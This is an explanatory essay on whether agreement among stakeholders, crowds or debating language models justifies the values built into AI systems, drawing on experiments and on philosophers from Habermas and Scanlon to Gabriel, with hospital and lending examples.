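If the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, their squared errors are 400 and 900, an average of 650. Their mean guess is 105, so the collective error is 25. Diversity, the average squared distance from the mean guess, is 625, which is the difference between those two errors. In the experiment, diversity fell and the collective error hardly changed, so the average individual error must have fallen too. Seeing the others' answers therefore helped the typical student but did very little for anyone relying on the group as a whole.

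The crowd's accuracy also depended on how the researchers averaged its answers. The true number of murders was 198. The ordinary mean of the students' first estimates was 838, because a few guesses were enormous. The geometric mean, which gives very large numbers less influence, was 174.

Social influence doesn't always have this effect. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on both how far a few people dominate the network and how the initial estimates are distributed.

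Discussion made estimates much more accurate in an experiment reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). At a public event, 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, had one minute to agree on each answer, and each gave revised estimates afterward. The average of just four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. Answering again without a discussion reduced the error by less than 3%.

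This fits with the Zurich result better than it may seem, because the Zurich students saw numbers without reasons, while people at the event could explain how they had reached theirs. In a laboratory follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreements. The groups at the event also remained separate. Answers moved closer together within each group but further apart between groups, so averaging across groups could still cancel out errors. The answers of only one or two groups were no better than the initial estimates of five or ten people.

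This is a reason for a hospital to hold four small workshops instead of one large one, and to keep the groups apart until each has reached its answer. If all four choose the same rule, that is better evidence that the rule is right than a unanimous meeting of twenty people. If they differ, as the three EARN teams did over fairness metrics, the hospital learns that a single team's agreement would have been misleading.

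### AI agents that agree on a wrong answer

Some developers have several language models debate a question and accept the answer once the models all agree. In April 2026, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *From Debate to Decision* with three models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models debated multiple-choice questions from eight fields for four rounds, and each question had up to ten possible answers. Stronger models now exist, so the error rates may be out of date.

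The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. After debate, they unanimously chose a wrong answer in 23.9% of these disputes, with a share of 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. When the researchers stopped the debate as soon as the models agreed, accuracy ranged from 67.9% in law to 94.9% in mathematics. Debate followed by a majority vote was still more accurate than the simpler methods the researchers tried, so the problem is treating unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe to use.

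To remedy this, the researchers have each model give a probability for every possible answer, then average the probabilities. They use a separate set of questions with known answers to choose a cut-off that the correct answer will exceed about 95% of the time. If exactly one answer exceeds the cut-off, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it sends the question to a person, along with any answers that remain plausible.

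At the end of the debates, this procedure flagged 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also 31.9% of the correct ones. Because correct agreement was much more common, a reviewer would have received about 480 wrong answers and 1,100 correct ones. On law questions, the procedure flagged nearly everything, including 95.9% of the correct unanimous answers. A simple rule that flags any question on which the leading answer's average probability is below 95% did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the correct ones. The more elaborate procedure adds a statistical guarantee and a list of plausible answers, which may make the reviewer's job easier.

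### When consensus is a sign of knowledge

Outside such experiments, people often have to judge an agreement without being able to check the answer. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that scientists' agreement is a reason to believe them when shared knowledge is the best explanation of it. Other possible explanations are luck, an error the group is unlikely to notice, and motives unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for instance, leading American geneticists published a consensus report that concealed major disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety.

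Miller proposes three conditions, which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Social calibration: members share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, and they agree about what they are agreeing to.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
- Social diversity: members differ in background, interests and other characteristics that could bias them.

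The 1994 UN population conference in Cairo probably failed the calibration condition. Countries agreed on terms such as "reproductive rights" but kept their own interpretations of them, much as "transparency" means different things in different AI guidelines. To show why diversity is a separate condition, Miller imagines a varied collection of studies that all find passive smoking harmless, which looks convincing until somebody discovers that tobacco companies helped to fund every study.

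Diversity is not enough, because people can reach the same error for different reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but the cause turned out to be bacteria. An influential paper appeared to have refuted the bacterial theory, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory under which one course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids.

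Miller developed the conditions for science, but a hospital could also use them to assess a workshop. Suppose the participants agree unanimously that relatives may see results only with the patient's permission. To test calibration, the facilitator could ask each participant separately about a patient who gave permission before an operation and is now unconscious. If their answers differ, they have agreed only on the rule's wording. To test consilience, the hospital could compare the rule with interviews, complaints and a trial of the consent screen, and look for evidence against it. To test diversity, it should check that the group included patients who are on bad terms with their families and people with no ties to the hospital or the supplier.

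The specification workshop in the Dutch lung trial would only partly meet Miller's conditions. Its limits on the app's advice were specific, which is good for calibration. But all three participants worked in health care, although one also had the disease, so shared professional habits could explain their preference for cautious advice. According to Miller, when a consensus fails the conditions, its members may still have good reasons for their view, but their agreement adds nothing to those reasons. The app's developers should therefore judge the cautious limits by the arguments and data behind them.

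### Questions without an answer key

Some questions raised in a workshop have factual answers. Participants might predict how many patients will change their minds about relatives' access after a diagnosis, and the hospital can count them later. If it keeps a record of these predictions, it can learn whose judgement to trust. But counting can't settle whether a daughter should ever hear a diagnosis before her mother does.

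The jury theorem doesn't necessarily exclude moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote, and a standard that a society had already constructed would be enough. If the group's own agreement made an answer correct, as some philosophers discussed in the next section hold, there would be no independent answer for the vote to find. In practice, though, nobody can measure how often people's moral judgements are right. A hospital can't tell whether its participants belong in the table's 60% column or its 40% column, and with 101 people the majority would almost always be right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. The hospital also can't identify the most reliable participants, or calibrate a cut-off as Wang and colleagues did. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people influence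 one another even more when a question has no predefined correct answer, though they did not test this.

Defenders of agreement can reply that other evidence may partly replace an answer key. One kind is agreement between people whose interests conflict. If hospital managers accept a consent rule that takes up staff time, and relatives accept it although it limits their access, self-interest does not explain their agreement well. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had traded concessions or shifted the burden to somebody absent. For example, a lender and its existing customers might agree on a strict test for new applicants because neither would bear the consequences.

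Judgements that survive new information also deserve more confidence. A facilitator could record people's views, present the strongest objections and the relevant facts, and ask again some weeks later. In the tree-harvesting experiment, choices made behind the veil of ignorance were more likely than others to survive new information, which suggests that self-interest did not drive them. But people can keep a view because they are stubborn, so the facilitator should ask how they would answer the objections.

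Another check is to test a proposed rule against cases that seem clear. Almost everyone would agree that a hospital should not give a patient's address to a violent former partner. If the rule would allow this, it is flawed, even if a workshop approved it unanimously. Such cases work a little like the questions with known answers in the AI study, but they are only as reliable as people's moral confidence, which has been wrong before.

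These checks can rule out bargaining, self-interest or ignorance of the facts as the explanation for an agreement, but they cannot establish that participants are right more often than chance. They work least well against a prejudice that nearly everyone in a society shares, because the opposed parties would both hold it and it would influence which cases seemed clear.

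## Objections to treating agreement as the standard of correctness

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. If a hospital's stakeholders agree that relatives may see results only with the patient's permission, one can similarly ask whether their agreement makes the rule right or whether they agreed because it was already right.

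If agreement makes a rule right, no consensus can be mistaken. The race adjustment in kidney medicine would have been right until the profession turned against it, and its early critics would have been wrong, even though much the same arguments later persuaded their colleagues. If a rule is right whether or not people agree on it, agreement is at most evidence for it, and the strength of that evidence depends on conditions like those of the jury theorem.

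### Agreement under ideal conditions

Some philosophers tie rightness to the agreement people would reach under ideal conditions, so an actual consensus can be mistaken if it formed under poor conditions.

Jürgen Habermas developed one such view, discourse ethics, in the 1980s. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the likely effects on each person's interests if people generally followed it. They would have to reach this agreement in a discussion that excludes nobody who could contribute, lets everyone question any claim, and puts no pressure on anyone except that of the better argument. In later work, Habermas argued that a factual claim can be false even if everyone in an ideal discussion accepts it, because the world may not be as they think. He held that moral norms have no such world to match, so their rightness consists in ideal agreement.

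T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), instead counts an act as wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, without adding them up. In his best-known example, Jones, a technician, is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. No single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's, so the station must rescue him at once. If the viewers voted, they might leave him in pain until the match ended.

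Socrates' question also applies to Scanlon's theory. Is an act wrong because people could reasonably reject any principle that allows it, or could they reasonably reject such a principle because the act is wrong? Scanlon replies that people can reject a principle because of ordinary facts, such as pain or the loss of control over private information, which don't presuppose that anything is wrong. Critics answer that these facts explain the wrongness by themselves, so agreement adds nothing. Whichever side is right, a hospital that follows Scanlon would look for the most serious objection any individual could raise, which may come from only one patient in a thousand.

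The result of an ideal agreement also depends on how a theorist describes the people who reach it. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), an essay on whether language models could judge impartially, notes that the economist John Harsanyi and John Rawls both put people behind a veil of ignorance but reached different conclusions. Suppose one rule gives half the group 10 units of benefit and the other half 2, while a second rule gives them 5 and 4. Harsanyi's choosers maximise their average expected benefit, so they take the first rule (6 against 4.5). Rawls's choosers compare the worst positions, so they take the second (4 against 2). A theorist therefore has to decide how cautious the ideal choosers are before working out what they would agree to.

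Real workshops fall well short of Habermas's conditions.

| Ideal condition | Dutch lung workshop | EARN fairness teams |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected can take part | Three health workers, one of whom also had the disease | 18 lay people standing in for all borrowers |
| Anyone can question any assumption | Participants could change the measures, but the researchers had picked the three values | The credit model already existed |
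| Only arguments change minds | Shared professional habits may explain the agreement | Two members dominated one team's debate |
| Discussion continues until the group has answered every objection | One workshop | One hour, after which some objections seem to have been dropped |

The Habermas Machine also fails to meet Habermas's conditions for discussion, since its participants never question one another. Habermas did not expect any actual discussion to meet them perfectly, and they are more useful as a list of defects to look for. If a hospital finds that nobody at its workshop was afraid of a relative, it should ask whether the group would still have agreed if someone with that fear had taken part.

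### From "people agree" to "people ought"

David Hume observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Going from "Ninety per cent of patients agree with this rule" to "The hospital ought to adopt it" is a step of this kind, and it needs a further premise.

Van de Poel, the philosopher behind the value hierarchy, gives designers a similar warning in the lecture slides *Design for values*. He describes stakeholders' values as "very important, but not enough". Some of what stakeholders want is a preference rather than a value, they may disagree, and they may overlook a value altogether. He also considers it a fallacy to take values from an official list merely because an authority issued it, though he concedes that such a list may reflect a legitimate consensus in society.

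The usual reply is that people ought to keep agreements they have freely made, which supplies the missing premise. If managers and patients agree that staff will answer every complaint within ten days, the managers acquire a duty they didn't have before. This works well when several arrangements would be acceptable and people mainly need to settle on one. But an agreement binds only the people who made it, and it can't authorise just anything. Two nurses who agree to falsify a log have no duty to do so. The premise is also a moral claim, and a hospital that justified it by citing another agreement would be relying on the same premise.

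Van de Poel suggests asking whether a property gives people a reason to respond positively to a thing. A car's safety does, while its red color probably doesn't. He does not expect people to agree on values, but thinks they might agree on what counts as a proper argument. A facilitator could apply this test by recording a reason beside each requirement and removing any that nobody can give a reason for.

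### People who were not there

An agreement covers only those who took part, which again raises Seth Baum's question of standing, known in political theory as the boundary problem. One answer is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. For the hospital's assistant, that means patients, relatives, staff and perhaps the people whose records trained it. For a chatbot sold worldwide, it could mean most of humanity. A narrower answer is to include only the people a decision compels, such as patients who cannot get treatment without the assistant. This group is easier to assemble but leaves out the daughter.

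Future people and animals can't take part in reaching a consensus. Suppose a dairy company builds a system that watches cows on camera and reports lameness. Farmers, vets, retailers and shoppers agree that it should report only severe cases, because treating mild ones costs more than it saves. Cows with mild lameness then stay in pain, even though everyone who can express a view has accepted the rule.

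Defenders of agreement can propose appointing a trustee to speak for those who are absent. Scanlon considers extending contractualism by asking what a trustee for an animal could reasonably reject. Hospitals already use proxies for unconscious patients, and the dairy company could give an independent vet the power to block a threshold. But the company can't tell whether the vet represents the cows well without some idea of what is good for cows that doesn't depend on what the vet agrees to. Trustees therefore help a group find the right answer more than they support the claim that agreement makes an answer right.

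### Preferences shaped by deprivation and pressure

People who take part in a consensus may also want too little. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers near Calcutta described their health as poor or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen argues that people who have never been able to expect much adjust to what they have. A system that allocated medical care based on those answers would have given priority to the widowers.

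This objection applies to methods that learn from preferences because they record choices without their causes. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The data look the same whether the person chose out of ambition or social pressure. They add that a record of preferences would show the abolition of slavery as a change of taste rather than as progress. The problem is widespread in AI research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of them on training with human feedback, so it may overstate how common this is in the field as a whole.

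Economists and philosophers have proposed correcting preferences before using them, for example by ignoring choices people make while addicted or asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues object that someone must still decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and can't do so by appealing to preferences. Correction can also go too far. A designer who assumes that no free person would let her family decide about her treatment will override patients who have thought about it and want their families to decide.

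Changing the conditions under which patients answer is safer than rewriting their answers. The hospital can ask patients about family access when no relative is in the room, tell them that refusing won't affect their care, and let them change their minds later. A preference that patients express under these conditions deserves more respect, though the widows might have given the same answers in private.

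### Rescher and Mouffe against consensus

In *Pluralism* (1993), Nicholas Rescher denied that rational inquiry or a decent society needs consensus, whereas the objections so far accept that consensus would be good if people could reach it properly. People have different experience and evidence, so they can all reason well and still disagree. Suppose one nurse has seen relatives bully patients and another has seen patients die alone. Both have learned something, but discussion may not bring them to the same view of family access. If a facilitator insists on agreement, they may produce a sentence vague enough for both to sign. Rescher would settle for acquiescence, in which people go along with an arrangement they don't agree with because continuing to fight would be worse.

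Powerless people acquiesce most readily. If a system can have only one setting, the people who lose are entitled to a better explanation than that resisting would leave them worse off. But Rescher's argument is a good reason to check whether the system needs a single setting. If the assistant can store each patient's choice about relatives, the two nurses only have to agree on what happens when a patient hasn't chosen.

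The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is more hostile to consensus. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus rests on power and excludes somebody, and that describing it as the outcome of reason hides this. Suppose a debt charity tells the lender's workshop that nobody should score applicants by computer, then leaves when the chair rules this out of order. The others choose a fairness metric, and the lender announces that its stakeholders have agreed. The record then omits the dispute that mattered most to the charity. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised a similar objection to Smart Check, and people know about that objection only because the city was unusually open. Neuman sees a parallel danger in language models, whose single moderate answer can hide the fact that people's judgements fall into several incompatible clusters.

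A lender still has to decide how to treat Monday's applications, and keeping the conflict alive doesn't settle that. Mouffe does want opponents to share a commitment to liberty and equality while they dispute what these mean, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". In practice, they would agree on values and keep contesting norms. A lender that took this seriously would publish the charity's objection beside the metric, describe the metric as a decision rather than a consensus, and set a date when the charity could reopen the question.

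### Relativism and the floor of rights

Moral relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or other group. If they are right, local agreement can be a standard of correctness, and differences like those in the Moral Machine data would be differences in what is right.

Disagreement alone doesn't establish relativism. Doctors once agreed on the wrong cause of stomach ulcers, and a correct answer existed all along. Relativists can reply that evidence eventually settled the ulcer question, while no experiment will settle the one about family access. That is a fair point, but many local differences can be explained without relativism. For example, a single rule, "tell the people this patient would want told", leads to different instructions for different patients in Seoul and Riyadh.

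Relativism also protects majorities rather than the minorities they mistreat. Suppose everyone in a district except a small religious minority agrees that the hospital's scheduling software should give that minority the last appointments. If local consensus decides what is right, members of the minority who complain are mistaken about morality as well as outvoted. They could answer that they are a society too, with their own consensus, and relativism offers no obvious way to decide which group sets the standard.

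A common reply is that stakeholders can settle the details, but no local agreement may override certain rights. Aizenberg and van den Hoven, for example, start from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Such a limit would rule out the appointment rule, but it raises the question of who has agreed to these rights. In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. South Africa, whose government had begun to build apartheid, abstained, and most colonised peoples had no vote. South Africa's government could have said that it never consented to the rights in the Declaration, so if they bound it anyway, something other than agreement made them binding.

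Defenders of agreement can respond that some rights are conditions for any agreement to count. A vote is not consent if the voters feared a beating, so the rights to speak, to know the facts and to refuse must come before agreement. Habermas defends basic rights partly in this way. The argument works for a minority that the majority has silenced, but it helps less if the minority speaks freely, loses the vote and is given the last appointments. Ruling out that result requires a claim about equal treatment that holds even if the majority rejects it.

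A designer may not need to settle what justifies the floor, because people from many religious and philosophical traditions support human rights for their own reasons. It is harder to settle how much the floor contains. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2020 that rights not to suffer harm have the widest support but give a system little guidance about what to do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. A company that sells scheduling software in forty countries could use the rights against harm to list requests that the software refuses everywhere. The list would block the district's rule but would not help with most of the choices in an ordinary appointment system.

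### From correctness to legitimacy

Many political philosophers respond to such problems with a weaker claim, that agreement can give people a reason to accept a rule while they still disagree about what is right. They don't take agreement to show that the rule is right.

Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is the most influential version. He thought free people would always hold different reasonable views of life, so a society could not base its institutions on any one of them. Its members might still support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own view. A devout nurse might support patient consent because she believes each person answers to God, and a secular patient might support it because he believes people own their lives. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side tolerated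 the other only while it couldn't win. If a hospital's managers accept the consent rule only because a patients' group might sue, they will drop it when the group can no longer afford to.

Rawls meant overlapping consensus to apply to a society's basic institutions, not to consent screens. An overlapping consensus also counts only reasonable views, so someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

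David Estlund doubts that a fair procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate. Tossing a coin is fair, but few people would accept it as a way of making laws. He also denies that superior knowledge entitles anyone to rule, because others can reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he defends "epistemic proceduralism", which holds that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view and tends to decide better than chance. Such a decision can be legitimate and still wrong. For example, a jailer should normally carry out the verdict of a properly conducted trial even if the jury has made a mistake.

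This again raises the problem of showing that a procedure decides value questions better than chance. Estlund suggests checking whether the procedure tends to avoid disasters that are bad on every reasonable view, such as famine and genocide. On a smaller scale, a hospital could test its procedure on clear cases, such as that of the violent former partner. A procedure that passes such tests has some claim to be obeyed on disputed questions, although the tests cover only the easy cases.

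Gabriel brought this approach to AI in 2020. He argued that even people who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on others. He said designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair, and proposed three ways to find them: an overlapping consensus on human rights, a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and democratic discussion and voting. But he also wanted a process that could cope with widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices. Correctness therefore still matters in his account, because a fair process can correct a society's error only if the society can be wrong. In a 2022 essay on justice, he also argued that AI systems that shape a society's main institutions must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the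 worst-off.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that two popular goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance for systems that serve many parties in many settings. They also argue that neither goal justifies a system to the people its actions affect. If a daughter asks an AI assistant for her mother's test results, following her intentions means handing them over, and being helpful to her may mean that too. Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI should instead follow principles that come from fair processes and can vary with context. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar position and suggests that the principles will depend partly on local customs and the practice in which the AI is used. A developer whose model serves both hospitals and lenders would therefore need more than one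 fair process, and a way to tell which principles apply to a given conversation.

Nobody can hold a new deliberation for every conversation, so some researchers want AI systems to estimate what the affected people would agree to, using simple rules for routine cases and fuller reasoning for unusual ones. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, think a modified version of this, centred on impartial deliberation, could help to identify principles and guide a system's reasoning. An estimate may well be the best option available when a hospital ward needs a decision at night. But the affected people have not endorsed it, so it lacks the feature that was supposed to make an agreement legitimate.

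### When agreement is supposed to justify coercion

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the argument from legitimacy step by step. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth.) People are uncertain about what is right and about whether a single right answer exists, so designers usually can't justify an AI system's rules by proving them correct. Democratic approaches try to fill this gap with a political justification, by giving everyone affected a say. To show that this prevents illegitimate coercion better than leaving the rules to experts, their defenders have to establish four things:

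- An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process would justify it.
- Experts could not prevent or justify it in another way.

Both claims are open to objection. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop, though it might if it were the only practical way to buy food. By this test, a film recommender hardly needs democratic approval, but the case for requiring it is much stronger for a hospital's only diagnostic assistant. The second claim relies on the judgement that coercion is normally wrong, which is hard to reconcile with general uncertainty about what is right, though people can be surer of some judgements than of others.

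Against the third claim, Steingrüber and Baum question how the procedure can be justified, since a free and equal vote already assumes that people should be free and equal, which some of those affected may reject. They also fear that people who disagree deeply would agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to regulate a system. Having experts add the missing rules would reintroduce coercion.

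Experts might also justify rules with a method for deciding under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral view by their confidence in it. Suppose an ethicist is 70% confident in a view on which telling relatives without permission does 10 units of harm, and 30% confident in a view on which excluding them does 20. Telling them has an expected harm of 7 and excluding them 6, so the assistant should not tell them. At 65% and 35%, the figures are 6.5 and 7, so it should. A patient might reasonably object to a rule that reverses when someone else's confidence shifts by five percentage points, especially since nobody knows how to measure harm on the same scale for both views.

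Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or democratic processes alone may not be enough, and that some uses may need both, along with safeguards against a few uniformly aligned systems dominating the market. They do not settle who should decide which questions. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov object that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions neither provide enough evidence that morally controversial outputs are correct nor make those outputs politically legitimate, according to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research group's summary of their article. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting rules into a model, and that experts or the public could choose the rules for any of them. This seems right about the techniques, but a developer that has used only human feedback would still have no claim to legitimacy.

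### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. It argues that such participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it creates injustices, produces moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call for it. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

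Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply to several of these points. They argue that participation isn't redundant, because laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law that required watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that voters had approved replacing translators with AI. Himmelreich observes that the most marginalised people lack the time and money to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that inclusion can exploit people, for instance when their unpaid advice mainly helps a company sell its product. They recommend paying participants and giving them control over how an organisation uses a system before asking them to help design it. Where people can't take part effectively, the organisation should find another way to represent them.

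Wielinga and Buijsman mainly argue that consulting people and taking them seriously treats them as equals, which matters even if the system stays the same. They cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which explaining how an algorithm divided goods did not make people see it as fairer. People did see it as fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants may simply have discovered that the division was already good. A company could also exploit the effect by offering controls that it expects nobody to use.

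In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) consider eight sceptical arguments misconceived but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. The objection about resources is still hard to answer for the company that sells hiring software to 500 employers. Himmelreich's alternative suits a public body such as Amsterdam's welfare department, where elected officials could stop Smart Check. It is less useful to people who depend on a private system that no agency supervises.

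### Agreeing on less than principles

People who cannot agree on principles may still be able to work together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in the 1990s that judges often agree on a result and a modest rule without agreeing on a theory behind it. He called these incompletely theorised agreements. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw something similar on an American commission that drew up rules for medical research on human subjects in the 1970s. Its members mostly agreed about particular kinds of research but gave different reasons.

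The hospital's participants could likewise agree that the consent field should start empty, without deciding whether autonomy belongs to individuals or to families. Their agreement would be testable and would avoid a philosophical dispute. But it would give little help with an unconscious patient, because extending the rule to a new case requires the reasons they left out. For a system used in many contexts, this approach means collecting decisions setting by setting, like legal precedents. If developers train a language model on those decisions, the model will still generalise from them somehow, in effect applying a theory that nobody agreed to. Cases that the participants have never discussed should therefore go to a person.

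Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, negotiated by the relevant stakeholders, instead of the preferences of a user or of humanity as a whole. People already rely on such norms. For example, a patient can work with an interpreter whose religion or politics they don't share if they know the interpreter will translate accurately and keep the conversation confidential. If one language model runs both a hospital's assistant and a lender's chatbot, each deployment could have its own role and confidentiality norms. The scheme fits less well when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot about a rash, a lease and a divorce in the same conversation. Roles can also be unjust, as the traditional duties of wives and servants were, so the people affected by a role need a part in negotiating it.

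In 2025, Joel Leibo and colleagues went further by rejecting the assumption that rational people would converge on one ethics if they talked for long enough, which is close to what Habermas's ideal requires. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and ask whether behaviour is appropriate, meaning that it fits the norms of a particular setting. People don't need a theory of humour to know that a joke may be appropriate among friends but not at a funeral. The four design principles they recommend are grounding behaviour in its context, letting communities customise systems, adapting continually as norms change, and dividing governance among several overlapping authorities.

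A developer following this approach would let each hospital adjust the assistant's values within limits, and would watch for complaints and expect the settings to change. This suits ordinary differences in manners, privacy and family involvement. But a community's norms can be unjust. If a district demanded software that gave a minority the last appointments, that software would be appropriate by the district's standards. Overlapping authorities offer some protection, because a regulator or court outside the district could overrule it. That works only if the outside authority judges by something other than what the district finds appropriate, and if patients can reach it before they miss treatment.
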